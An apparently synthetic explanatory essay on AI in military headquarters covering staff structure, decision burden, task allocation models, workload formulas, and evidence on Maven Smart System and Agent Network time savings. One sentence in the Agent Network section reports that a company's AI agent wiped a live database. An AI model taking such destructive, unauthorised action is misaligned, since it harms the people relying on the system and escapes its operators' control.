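# AI in military headquarters: efficiency, workload and human judgement

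## What does a military headquarters decide, and what makes deciding a burden?

A commander directs forces through a military headquarters, which is both a group of people and the place where they work. These people establish what is happening, work out what the force could do next, and turn the commander's choice into orders. Some choices are large, such as when to attack and how many casualties to risk, but many are small, such as which road a convoy takes, which battery fires at which target, and where the fuel goes. Armed forces have begun to give parts of this work to artificial intelligence (AI), which can sort intelligence reports, draft plans, and match weapons to targets. Its advocates expect headquarters to get more done with fewer people and decision-makers to carry a lighter burden, but it is not obvious that one benefit brings the other.

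### Commander and staff

Command and control is the exercise of authority over military forces, together with the people, procedures and equipment that support it. In the U.S. Army's manual on the subject, *Mission Command* (2019), command authority belongs to an individual officer, not an institution, and that officer alone answers for what the unit does or fails to do.

A commander cannot read every report or check every bridge alone, so a staff of officers and others gathers information, plans and coordinates on the commander's behalf. The staff also advises the commander, writes the orders and monitors whether the operation is going as intended. It makes many decisions itself, within limits the commander sets, which leaves the commander free to make the most important ones.

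Until the late eighteenth century, a general usually handled intelligence, supply and planning with informal help from subordinates who had no training for it. Austria's failures at the Battle of Leuthen in 1757 showed that its commander-in-chief needed others to share the work, and after reforms in 1769 the Austrian army had a permanent staff of 30 officers. Napoleon's chief of staff, Berthier, ran an efficient office for issuing orders, but Napoleon still ran intelligence and planning himself, and the work eventually became too much even for him. Prussia adopted the Austrian approach and in 1814 legally established a staff for each division and corps.

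Most NATO armies now divide a staff into numbered sections: 1 for personnel, 2 for intelligence, 3 for operations, 4 for logistics, 5 for plans and 6 for communications, with 7 to 9 often covering training, finance and relations with civilians. In *The Machine Staff*, Richards and Arrington (2026) explain the division as a way of spreading mental work. Intelligence changes by the hour, as does the condition of friendly units, terrain and supply limit what can be done, and new decisions keep arriving. Each section therefore handles one part of the problem, but somebody then has to put the parts back together.

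### From report to order

*Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026), a paper on planning in large-scale combat operations, uses the example of a division to show how the work fits together. The division, a formation of ten thousand soldiers or more, is moving forward through another unit's positions and must then cross a river.

Reports come in from scouts, aircraft, subordinate units and the headquarters above. Each section uses them to maintain its running estimate, a continuously updated assessment of the situation in its own field. For the crossing, the intelligence section would track the enemy on the far bank, and the logistics section would track fuel and bridging equipment. An estimate contains facts and assumptions, such as that a certain road will bear tanks. The staff must later confirm or drop the assumptions, and the estimate should end in a recommendation. Many estimates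 fall short of this. The Center for Army Lessons Learned, which collects lessons from U.S. exercises and operations, found that the running estimates displayed in command posts did not give commanders enough to understand the fight and decide.

The staff then moves from the estimates to a plan. The U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), whose planning chapters have since been replaced by the Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022), lays out seven steps. The staff receives the mission and analyses it. It then develops courses of action, each a possible way to carry out the mission, such as a night crossing at two sites or a crossing at one site behind heavy artillery fire. It war-games each option by playing through how the enemy might respond, then compares the results. The commander approves one option, and the staff writes and sends out the order.

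A division at war runs through these steps repeatedly. While one cell controls the current move, a second, with five authorised posts, finishes the order for the river crossing, and a third, with nine, plans the defence that will follow it. The nine planners hand a day-by-day schedule to the next cell, which refines it into blocks of two or four hours. Harrell estimates that a properly manned plans cell needs about two days for the whole process, and considers it unrealistic to complete it every day. In the exercises that Army trainers observed, the usual daily timetable gave the planners one working meeting. Because the timetable was so crowded, plans tended to go straight from a first concept to the choice of targets, without the war-gaming that would have tested them.

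Vego (2018), in *The Bureaucratization of the U.S. Military Decisionmaking Process*, blames the process itself for the burden. Vego, a professor at the U.S. Naval War College, counts 18 substeps in the Army's mission analysis alone, several of them administrative, and objects that staffs brief the commander at almost every stage, which would be unnecessary if the commander were truly making the decision. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, considers the process sound but says staffs need time and training to master it. Vego's case is incomplete because a count of substeps does not show how long a practised staff spends on them. It does, however, raise the possibility that some of the staff work being automated may not be worth doing at all.

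Another remedy is to make fewer decisions at the top. Under mission command, commands state the commander's intent and leave subordinates to decide how to achieve it. The division commander might order a brigade to hold the far bank by dawn so that the armour can pass; if the enemy is shelling the planned site, the brigade commander picks another without asking. The idea grew out of Prussia's reforms after Napoleon defeated it at Jena in 1806. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, warned that a commander who keeps intervening takes over other people's tasks and adds to his own until he can no longer do them all. The U.S. Army cautions that senior officers who can watch small units over modern networks are also tempted to direct them.

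### Why headquarters grew

Benjamin Jensen, a scholar of military strategy and a U.S. Army reserve officer, argues in *AI is about to reshape command structures* (Defense One, 2025) that Napoleon would still recognise the structure of a modern staff. But staffs have grown, because aircraft, satellites and computer networks brought new information, weapons and decisions, and headquarters added people to deal with them. A U.S. Army commander today may have an air liaison officer, a space support team, a cyberspace planning team and a psychological operations team attached to the headquarters, in addition to the numbered sections.

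Growth of this kind began before satellites. The intelligence staff of the U.S. War Department grew from 1,000 people in 1941 to 2,500 at the end of the Second World War, and its size became a management problem. This is partly because the number of pairs of sections that may have to coordinate grows faster than the number of sections. Six sections make 15 pairs, and nine make 36. If a cyber team is to blind a radar just as aircraft come into its range, the cyber, intelligence, air and operations staffs must all agree on a time, and if one changes its plan, the others must revisit theirs.

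Better information technology has not obviously fixed this. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, observes that over half a century armed forces came to depend more on information systems and also had more trouble with coordination. The two trends could have separate causes, but they give reason to doubt that adding more software will make a headquarters simpler.

Large headquarters are also easy to find. *Smaller Footprint*, published by the Association of the United States Army, describes a brigade command post that took 10 to 20 hours to set up or take down and used up to 5,000 feet (about 1,500 metres) of network cable. Enemy scouts could tell from its size that they were looking at a brigade or a division. Radio emissions also reveal command posts. American soldiers call the biggest ones "TOC Mahals", from "tactical operations center". An article in War on the Rocks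 says these help a staff work as a team, but that in Ukraine, Russian forces would destroy one before its crew had finished laying the cable.

This has happened to Russian headquarters. *Graveyard of C2 nodes* (2024), published on The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website ("C2" is command and control), includes the case of Lieutenant General Yakov Rezantsev, commander of Russia's 49th Army. Ukrainian officials say that a strike on his command post at Chornobaivka airfield, near Kherson, killed him on 25 March 2022. The U.S. Army treats effectiveness and survival as a trade-off. A large post makes face-to-face work easier, while a small one is easier to protect but may lack the capacity to control the fight. This trade-off has led to interest in software that might let a small staff do a large staff's work, and to various proposals to replace the traditional staff altogether.

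### Four parts of decision burden

Decision burden is the load on a decision-maker from the number of decisions, the information they involve, time pressure and responsibility. Distinguishing these sources matters because a tool can relieve one and leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

Mission command addresses one part of this burden, the number of decisions. The U.S. Army accepts that no single person can keep up with all the decisions that combat demands. Commanders delegate some of them to subordinates, and standing procedures settle others in advance, such as where everyone sits in a command post. The number also depends on how many direct subordinates a commander has. The British general Ian Hamilton thought that a person works best when directing three to six others. A commander with more direct subordinates has more to settle, but if each commander has fewer, the army needs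 extra layers of command, which slow the flow of information.

Handling information is a burden even when people have little to decide. A commander with one decision to make may have several hundred relevant reports, some of them wrong. Each request for more information adds work, because a unit in the field must write a report and the headquarters must read it. Officers who wait for perfect information can therefore exhaust the people who supply it.

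Time pressure forces a commander to choose between acting now on poor information and acting later on better information. It also passes down the chain of command. U.S. planners use a one-third/two-thirds rule, in which a headquarters spends a third of the available time on its own plan and leaves the rest to its subordinates. If the river crossing is 72 hours away, the division should publish its order within 24. The brigade then has 48 hours and should use 16, and the battalion, with 32 left, should use about 11. If the division takes twelve hours too long, everyone below it has twelve fewer hours. When hardly any time remains, a commander may decide by intuition, recognising a pattern from experience instead of comparing options. This is fast, but only as good as the commander's experience. Tired people do it badly, and the Army advises commanders to plan their own sleep and leave a deputy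 in charge while they rest.

Unlike the other three, moral and legal responsibility does not shrink when others help. Commanders can delegate authority, but they stay accountable for what their subordinates do with it. Army doctrine puts the mission before the soldiers when duties conflict, so a commander may have to give an order that will kill people in the unit. The laws of war add duties towards people outside the unit. A good summary shortens the reading but does not reduce the commander's responsibility. If faster staff work doubles the number of strikes a commander approves in a day, the commander is accountable for twice as many.

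### The kinds of AI involved

The term AI covers several different technologies. Image recognition finds objects in pictures, such as targets among clutter (Hinote, 2024, *Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams*). Optimisation software searches many combinations for a good one, for example to assign weapons to targets or pair aircraft with the tankers that will refuel them. Hinote, a retired U.S. Air Force general, points out that an experienced planner can quickly see whether a tanker schedule is right, which makes such a tool easier to trust than one whose answers nobody can check.

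Large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text, can summarise reports and draft plans. The Pentagon added one, ChatGPT Mil, to its GenAI.mil platform in August 2026. An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that carries out a series of steps towards a goal. The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026. Richards and Arrington report that it continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and turns what it finds into options for commanders within seconds, while people still select the targets. Larger products, such as the U.S. military's Maven Smart System, combine several of these technologies. All of them can serve as decision-support systems, which analyse, rank or recommend while a person still formally makes the decision.

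### Three meanings of efficiency

A headquarters is efficient if it produces a lot of useful output for the time and people it has. In arguments about AI, "efficiency" can mean speed, output per person or quality of result, and people often treat evidence of one as evidence of the others.

A 2025 test at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, which Richards and Arrington describe, shows the difference between speed, quality and output per person. An AI system produced courses of action in less than a minute, while human planners took about 19 minutes. The system also did better on one measure of quality, with evaluators rating 97 percent of its solutions viable and tactically valid, against 48 percent of the humans'. Output per person is harder to judge because the vendor had already cleaned the spreadsheets, put the data into a common form and translated the written material, and those hours of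 work should be counted too.

Viability is also a modest standard, meaning roughly that a plan could work with the fuel and forces available, not that it is the best plan or would beat a clever enemy. One operator at Nellis called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. Even a small gap in a plan can be serious. In *Planning*, Pitts (2025), a retired U.S. colonel, recalls the rehearsal for a battalion's night attack in which four companies were to follow the same route. At the end, a company commander asked which company went first, and the staff had not decided.

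A staff with more time might have noticed, and time is what AI seems best able to provide. If software cut two days of planning to one, the planners could spend the second day war-gaming, the step that busy divisions leave out. Or the commander could issue the order a day early and start on the next one. That would raise the tempo, the rate at which a force makes and carries out decisions, and so increase the number of decisions somebody has to make and answer for. Writing in Defense One, Jensen looks forward to both, predicting that officers freed from making slides and updating estimates will ask more "what if" questions, issue commands faster and run several planning groups at once. But the same hour can't be used for both, and it is an open question whether officers will use the time AI saves to think longer or to make more decisions.

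## How can work be divided between officers and machines?

How much time a machine saves, and for whom, depends on which tasks it takes over. Engineers call the assignment of work to people or machines task allocation, or function allocation, and they debated it long before military headquarters began using AI.

### Fitts's list and its critics

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on how people and machines might share the work of a future air traffic control system. It included 11 statements about whether people or machines were better at particular tasks. Almost every study of task allocation still begins with these statements, according to *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011).

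| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
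| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

On a literal reading, a designer automates whatever machines do better and leaves the rest to people. When an army division crosses a river, a machine would calculate how long 400 vehicles would take to cross one bridge, and an officer would judge whether the enemy's silence on the far bank is a trap.

Some of the left-hand column is out of date. In 2011 de Winter and Dodou noted that machines beat people at recognising faces in some conditions, and that machine learning is a kind of inductive reasoning. Language models now draw on far more text than any officer could read. Fitts and his nine co-authors expected changes like these, and wrote that nobody could foresee what engineers would build machines to do.

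A more serious objection would hold even if someone updated the list every year. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject the idea of substitution, that a machine can take over one task and leave everything around it unchanged. (MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at", is the nickname of Fitts's approach.) They argue that automation changes what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Suppose a language model takes over the nightly intelligence summary. The analyst must now check a summary of reports that nobody in the section has read, and may struggle when the commander asks a question that the summary doesn't cover. Other sections may start asking for summaries too, since they seem to take no effort to produce. Dekker and Woods would therefore replace the question of who does what with "How do we make them get along together?"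 *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a critical history on Dekker's website, adds that human factors engineering aimed from the start to make people perform more reliably, like the machines beside them.

De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory of what tends to get automated rather than a manual for designers. They object that talk of partnership between people and machines does not settle whether an engineer should automate a particular function. They also show that the 1951 report was more careful than its reputation suggests. It urged "great caution" about assuming that people could monitor a complex automatic machine and take over when it broke down, because people cannot decide well in an emergency unless they were following the situation just before it. It also warned that pilots who relied on the autopilot might lose their skill at flying by hand. Fitts later called the attempt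 to make a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

The two positions are closer than they look. Anyone who buys software for a headquarters has to specify which functions it will perform, so they still have to decide who does what. But Dekker and Woods are right that the answer is incomplete if it leaves out the tasks that automation creates, most obviously checking the machine's work.

Earlier critics of the list argued that if engineers can describe a task exactly, they can build a machine to do it, so people are left with the tasks nobody can describe. Language models undermine this argument because they can draft a passable order, although nobody has written down exactly how an officer writes one. The difficulty of describing a task is therefore no longer a good guide to whether people will keep doing it.

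### Four stages, each automated to its own degree

A machine can do part of a job, but Fitts's list treats each job as a single block. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage a little, a lot or not at all. The paper starts from the premise that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", a point Dekker and Woods pressed two years later.

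Suppose enemy guns start shelling the division's crossing site, and a radar that tracks shells in flight gives a rough idea of where they came from. The table shows how little or how much a headquarters might automate at each stage.

| Stage | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | An officer reads the radar report and asks a drone crew to look at the area | Software sends the nearest drone as soon as the radar picks up a shell |
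| Analysis | An analyst watches the video and marks what looks like a howitzer | Software identifies the howitzer, fixes its position and lists the buildings nearby |
| Decision | An artillery officer works out which battery should fire, with what, or whether to hold fire | Software chooses the battery and ammunition, and the battery fires unless an officer objects |
| Action | The staff pass the order by radio and crews aim the guns by hand | Software sends the aiming data and the guns turn by themselves |

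For the decision stage, engineers often use a ten-level scale that goes back to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978. At level 1 the person gets no help. At level 2 the software offers a full set of options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 just one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 to level 9 it acts first and reports less and less to the person, and at level 10 it acts without involving the person at all.

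An officer can stop the guns at both level 5 and level 6, but if the officer has gone to answer a telephone, the guns fire only at level 6. A description such as "a person supervises every engagement" could fit either level.

The stages also depend on each other. A headquarters might automate much of the analysis but leave the decision to an officer, who picks one of three artillery batteries from a list. If the software has mistaken a tractor for a howitzer, any of the three would fire on the tractor. So a low level of automation at the decision stage does not by itself give the officer control of the outcome.

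Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that designers choose the levels by proposing a setting and then considering how it affects the people involved. Designers first assess mental workload, complacency, loss of skill, and situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. They then consider the automation's reliability, the consequences of a wrong decision or action, and how easily the system fits with others. For the howitzer, this favours automating the gathering stage before automating the decision, because a drone sent to an empty field only wastes a flight, while a shell fired at the wrong farmyard may kill the people who live there.

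Real work does not always follow the four stages in order. An officer who sees the proposed target may ask for another look, which sends the work back to the gathering stage, and a commander may have decided what to do before the analysis arrives. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, agree with Kaber, another researcher, that models of this type may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that their predictions can differ frustratingly from real life. The scheme is probably more useful for describing a system precisely than for predicting how well a staff will work with it.

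### Moving work while the operation runs

Both methods so far produce a fixed allocation. The designer decides who does what, and the arrangement stays the same on a quiet night and during an attack. The advantage is that everyone knows who does which job. But either a person or a computer could do many tasks acceptably, and the engineer William Rouse, whom de Winter and Dodou quote, saw no reason to assign those tasks permanently to one of them. Under adaptive allocation, work moves between people and machines as conditions change. An intelligence officer might read every incoming report on a quiet night, and software might take over the routine ones when forty arrive in ten minutes.

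Moving work between officer and machine requires a trigger, which can be an event, such as the start of an enemy attack, or a sign that performance is slipping, such as a growing pile of unread messages or a run of errors. Researchers have also tried physiological measures and computer models that estimate a person's workload from the circumstances. De Winter and Dodou describe a system for cars that estimated the driver's workload from age, speed and the curve of the road, and delayed messages when the workload was high. They doubt that such calculations would work outside a laboratory. The simplest trigger is for the officer to ask for help, although a badly overloaded officer may not have time to ask.

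These triggers detect some parts of decision burden better than others. Software can count messages and measure how long they wait, so it can detect too much information or too little time, but it can't easily detect responsibility. If an officer's only decision is whether to shell a village that enemy troops have occupied, a system that counts messages would classify the officer as underemployed and might well assign more work.

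An unexpected transfer of work between officer and machine can do more harm than the overload it was meant to relieve. Suppose that at 02:00 software starts comparing fire missions with the list of places the division must not hit. If the officer doesn't notice, both do the job and the officer's workload doesn't fall. At 02:20 the message backlog shrinks and the software hands the job back. If the officer misses that too, nobody checks the missions. Even an officer who notices must take over without having followed the last twenty minutes, which is the danger the 1951 report described for air traffic controllers. The timing is worse still when software hands work back because it can't cope, since the cases it can't handle are often hard for people as well.

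Some of this is avoidable. The software can announce the change and wait for the officer to accept it. It can also use two thresholds, for example taking over at twenty unread messages and handing back only at five, so that the job doesn't keep changing hands when the count hovers around a single number. Another approach is to avoid handovers. Researchers on automated driving distinguish traded control, in which either the driver or the car steers, from shared control, in which both steer at once. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) debate the two in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*. The nearest equivalent in a headquarters might be a target list that an officer and a program both keep up to date, with each able to see the other's changes. The officer would save less time this way but would never have to catch up after a handover.

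Adaptive allocation can also apply to a whole organisation. Shlapak, Luo and colleagues describe a method for reassigning work when a mission loses a piece of equipment or a decision-maker, in *A Software Environment for the Design of Organizational Structures*. A program searches for the next-best assignment of the remaining work. If this assignment breaks one of the organisation's limits, the program regroups the equipment and changes who controls what, adjusting the old groups instead of starting again. If no workable arrangement exists, the commander has to abort the mission.

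### Calculating each person's load

The program came out of a longer effort to treat the design of a headquarters as a mathematical problem. Georgiy Levchuk, Krishna Pattipati, David Kleinman and others developed the models with money from the U.S. Office of Naval Research. *Normative Design of Organizations—Part I* (Levchuk, Levchuk and colleagues, 2002) describes a mission as a set of tasks. Each task has a duration, a location and a list of the resources it needs, such as artillery or mine clearing, and some tasks cannot start until others have finished. Ships, aircraft and ground units, which the model calls platforms, supply the resources. Decision-makers control the platforms, and each decision-maker can handle only a limited amount of work.

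The design proceeds in three phases. The planner schedules platforms to tasks, then sorts the platforms into groups and gives each group to one decision-maker, and finally works out who should report to whom. Workload enters in the second phase. Levchuk, Levchuk and colleagues (2002), in *Normative Design of Organizations—Part II*, measure a decision-maker's own workload by the number of platforms that person controls, and coordination by the number of tasks shared with others. A later paper, Levchuk, Kleinman and colleagues (2005), in *Congruence of Human Organizations and Missions*, replaces the counts with the load of the tasks and the time that people spend on them together. For a decision-maker m, the later version is:

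I(m) = the sum of w(j) over every platform j that m controls

D(m,n) = the sum of t(i) × u(i,m) × u(i,n) over all tasks i

E(m) = the sum of D(m,n) over every other decision-maker n

CW(m) = α × I(m) + β × E(m)

Here w(j) is the load of platform j's tasks, and t(i) is the time that task i takes. The term u(i,m) is 1 if m works on task i and 0 if not, so D(m,n) is the total time of the tasks that m and n do together. If two officers share a 20-minute task and a 10-minute task, D is 30. I is a person's own workload, E is the coordination workload and CW is the total. The weights α and β reflect how taxing the planner thinks each kind of work is.

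In the 2002 model the goal is to make the largest CW in the organisation as small as possible. The average would be a poor target, because it can look healthy while one person drowns. The 2005 paper uses a different measure to compare organisations that finish a mission in the same time or achieve the same results, the root mean square of the N workloads:

Θ = √[(CW(1)² + CW(2)² + … + CW(N)²) / N]

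Two officers with loads of 40 and 40 score 40. Loads of 70 and 10 have the same average but score 50, because squaring gives extra weight to the heavier load.

Reducing people's individual workload can increase the work of coordinating with each other. When Levchuk and colleagues minimised individual workload, the resulting design required dense coordination. Hierarchy adds more coordination work when two subordinates can communicate only through their superior, who then has to handle everything they need to settle. In simulations with 30 tasks and seven platforms, four or five decision-makers gave the best compromise between the average load and the heaviest one. Finding the exact best design takes too long for large problems, so planners have to accept a good approximation.

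The best division also depends on the mission. In one of the 2005 paper's examples, two officers control four platforms, two of each type. If every task needs two platforms of the same type, each officer should control one type. Each then has a load of 2, and the mission ends after two units of time. If each officer has one platform of each type instead, they must coordinate on every task, their loads rise to 4, and the mission takes three units. This mixed division is better when every task needs one platform of each type.

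Levchuk and colleagues tested this with people in 2002. Eight teams at the Naval Postgraduate School in California carried out simulated 35-minute missions, in organisations that either suited the mission or did not. The score reflected the value of the tasks and how accurately and how early the team completed them. The model predicted that a mismatch would lower the score by 8.7 percent in one mission and 9.8 percent in the other, but the scores fell by 21.7 and 39.6 percent.

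The model picked the better organisation both times but underestimated how much worse the other would perform, by a factor of about two and a half in one mission and four in the other. It assumed that arranging help between decision-makers always took 50 seconds and that accumulated work never harmed their performance. It also required every task to be done perfectly, whereas the real teams gave up some accuracy to act sooner. Eight teams is a small sample, but coordination between people is probably a greater burden than the formula suggests, which matters to anyone who plans a staff this way. The inputs are uncertain too, because designers can only estimate what a mission will demand, as Levchuk, Meirina and colleagues (2001) acknowledge in *Design and Analysis of Robust and Adaptive Organizations*.

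### Two officers, four tasks and a machine

In an invented example, two equally capable officers have four planning tasks. Choosing the crossing sites (task A) takes 30 minutes, choosing the approach roads (B) takes 20, estimating fuel (C) takes 20, and planning the evacuation of the wounded (D) takes 10. The tasks can start at any time and in any order. But the choices of sites and roads depend on each other, so if different officers do A and B, each must spend 5 minutes coordinating with the other.

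| Division of work | Busiest officer | Other officer | Work ends after | Total labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D / B and C | 30 + 10 + 5 = 45 min | 20 + 20 + 5 = 45 min | 45 min | 90 min |
| A and B / C and D | 30 + 20 = 50 min | 20 + 10 = 30 min | 50 min | 80 min |
| A and a check of B / C and D, with a machine doing B | 30 + 6 = 36 min | 20 + 10 = 30 min | 36 min | 66 min |

Without a machine, the two officers need at least 45 minutes, however the tasks are split. A planner who wants to limit the heaviest load would therefore give A and D to one officer and B and C to the other. The staff would finish five minutes sooner than if one officer did both A and B, but would do ten more minutes of work in total, all of it coordination.

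Which split is better depends on what the planner measures. If a minute of coordination is more than twice as taxing as a minute of an officer's own work, the weighted load of the faster split exceeds 50, and keeping A and B together also results in a lower heaviest load. Even at equal weights, keeping them together gives a lower root mean square, 41.2 compared with 45, although Levchuk and colleagues did not design this measure for comparing organisations that finish at different times.

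Now suppose a machine does B almost at once and the officer on A checks the result in 6 minutes. The work ends after 36 minutes and takes 66 minutes of labour, 24 fewer than the fastest split without the machine. Replacing a 20-minute task with a 6-minute check saves 14 of those minutes. The other 10 are saved because one officer now handles both the sites and the roads, so the two officers no longer have to coordinate. If the officer on C and D did the check instead, they would have to coordinate again and the work would take 41 minutes. If the officer on A needed 15 minutes for the check, the staff would finish no sooner than before.

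What the officers gain depends on how often new work arrives. Without the machine, a new set of four tasks every 45 minutes kept both officers busy all the time under the fastest split. With the machine and the same rate of arrival, the busier officer works for 36 of every 45 minutes (80 percent) and has nine minutes to rest, think or check the roads again. If the headquarters instead takes on a new set every 36 minutes, that officer again has no free time. Over a 12-hour shift, the staff completes 20 sets instead of 16, and the officer is responsible for 20 road plans that a machine wrote. Because there is no free time between sets, one that overruns delays every set after it.

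### Allocation with language models and agents

A conventional program does a fixed job, so designers can decide once which part of the work it will do. With a language model, the division can change from one request to the next. An officer who asks for a summary of the night's reports hands over some of the analysis. If the officer then asks for the best response, they hand over part of the decision too, perhaps without anyone in the headquarters having decided that the model should have that role. The stages and levels are still useful, but they apply to each request rather than to the system as a whole.

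The Pentagon's Agent Network heavily automates gathering and analysis but leaves the choice of targets to people. Its automation at the decision stage is roughly level 2 or 3. Richards and Arrington describe how this one system divides the work, but don't show that the division is better than another. The 2025 test at Nellis doesn't show it either, because it compared a machine with human planners and did not have them share a job.

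Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) list role allocation among the key challenges in teaming people with machines in their survey *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, which has two co-authors from the U.S. Army's research laboratory. They stress that team members need a shared understanding of the task and of one another's roles, which is harder to maintain if roles shift with every request. They also cover an earlier review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems. Most of those studies took place in laboratories and had limited application to the real world.

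Hagos, El Alami and Rawat (2024), in *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations*, go further and include the best allocation of functions in a proposed framework for military use. People would set the direction of the mission and make the high-level decisions, while AI systems would process data in real time and carry out specific tasks. Hagos and colleagues justify this division by citing human adaptability, intuition and creativity, and the computing power and precision of AI. Their reasoning is close to Fitts's list, applied to newer machines. They drew the framework from published research, not from an experiment with officers.

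*Fitts' List Revisited* (Mol, Prendergast and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on allocation, but one in which a person and a robot shared control of position and force in a physical task. The same approach could work for a headquarters. Several staffs would use the same language model on the same problem, and the experimenters would vary only who drafts, who checks and who decides. They would need to record each officer's workload as well as the finishing time, because the fastest division in the two-officer example was not the one with the least work.

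## How much time and manpower does AI save?

Most of the public evidence on this question comes from the Maven Smart System, which U.S. forces already use in war, and a series of U.S. Air Force experiments that began in 2025. The boldest claims are about Maven, but the Air Force took more measurements.

### How Maven carries a target from detection to order

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to bring AI to the armed forces. Its main software platform, the Maven Smart System, puts sensor data, friendly units and possible targets on one map. The data company Palantir is the lead contractor. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

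Suppose once more that an enemy howitzer is shelling a division's river crossing. Maven first combines the data. In 2024 the version at U.S. Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Computer-vision software searches the drone and satellite images and puts a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. An analyst compares the image with radar or intercepted signals on the same map, then confirms or rejects the label.

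After an analyst confirms the howitzer, the staff still has other steps to complete before firing at it. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) lists the steps that soldiers of the U.S. 18th Airborne Corps practised with Maven. After identifying and locating an object, they had to rule out anything they could not lawfully attack, prioritise the remaining targets, and assign each one to a unit that could fire.

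For that last step, the software proposes and ranks the weapons within reach. The user can compare how soon each could strike, its distance and the fuel it needs, and might choose an armed drone twelve minutes away. Maven passes the request up the chain of command, and once the right officer approves it, the user can send the order from the same screen. Sensors then show the result, and analysts store their damage assessment in the system.

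AI mostly removes the manual work of collecting information and moving it between systems. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the work now done in Maven used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to another by hand. Some analysts worked from printouts from terminals in different places. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon put the number of systems Maven had replaced at "six, eight, ten".

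Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, estimates that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data, which left 3 percent, or 18 minutes of a ten-hour shift, for analysis. If software did all the gathering, they could spend 33 times as long on analysis. The real gain is probably smaller, because Cukor's figure is rough, he has a stake in the project, and analysts now have to review machine-made labels. But even if gathering took only 80 percent of their time, automating all of it could give them five times as long for analysis.

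Maven does some work that no one was doing before. In Iraq and Afghanistan, drones recorded footage that no one watched. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images. Software that searches those images does not save 85 years of labour, because no headquarters would have assigned people to do it. The software finds more possible targets, which people then have to review. Automated search can therefore increase both what a headquarters produces and its staff's workload.

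Estimates of Maven's overall effect on speed are hard to assess. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency credited computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase, but without a published baseline for either. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it infers this from what the software lets people do and cites no test that compared the quality of decisions.

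The number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, during the war with Iran, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps extended access across the service from 1 October. This growth suggests that people find Maven useful, or that their commanders do, but it doesn't show that Maven reduces the number of staff needed.

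### Agent Network

With Maven, a person typically starts the sequence by selecting a detection on the map. The Pentagon's Agent Network is meant to present options without a request. If it works, it will also save people the effort of noticing that something needs a decision. The Pentagon is developing it with its Pacific, Southern and European commands, and the main contractors are Palantir and Lumbra, a newer company.

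Officials at the Department of War (the Defense Department's current name) announced the system's launch in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. They promised options "within seconds" and rigorous testing but gave no results. "Within seconds" is therefore the system's intended speed, not a measured time saving.

Outside opinion is divided. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes Illia Pashkov, the founder of a technology company, who has watched agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He also mentions a company whose agent wiped a live database. Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argued in 2025 that a language model performs a limited number of operations for each token (a word or part of a word), and so must fail at tasks that need more.

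Sikka's argument is a good reason not to trust a model that answers a complicated scheduling problem in one go. It is less convincing against agents, which can work through a problem in many steps or pass the calculation to ordinary optimisation software. A defence intelligence official outside the programme raised a more practical worry, telling Defense One that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge. If an agent saves an analyst two hours but someone else spends an hour checking its logs, the headquarters saves only one hour.

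### Twenty people and two thousand

The most quoted figure about manpower comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, which helped develop Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell that, in the 2003 Iraq war, handled time-critical targets, which are those that may soon move or vanish. The 2003 cell drew on more than 2,000 staff and is widely considered the most efficient in U.S. military history. CSIS presents the comparison as the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity, but it repeats Probasco's wording, so the two sources report a single finding.

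Taken literally, each person did the work of a hundred. There are several reasons to doubt this.

Scarlet Dragon was a series of exercises that began with simple simulations and built up to units firing live rounds at practice targets. The cell in 2003 had to find real Iraqi forces that were trying to hide, and a mistake could kill civilians or friendly troops. People in that position may well check more and ask more colleagues, and some of those 2,000 people may have been there for that purpose.

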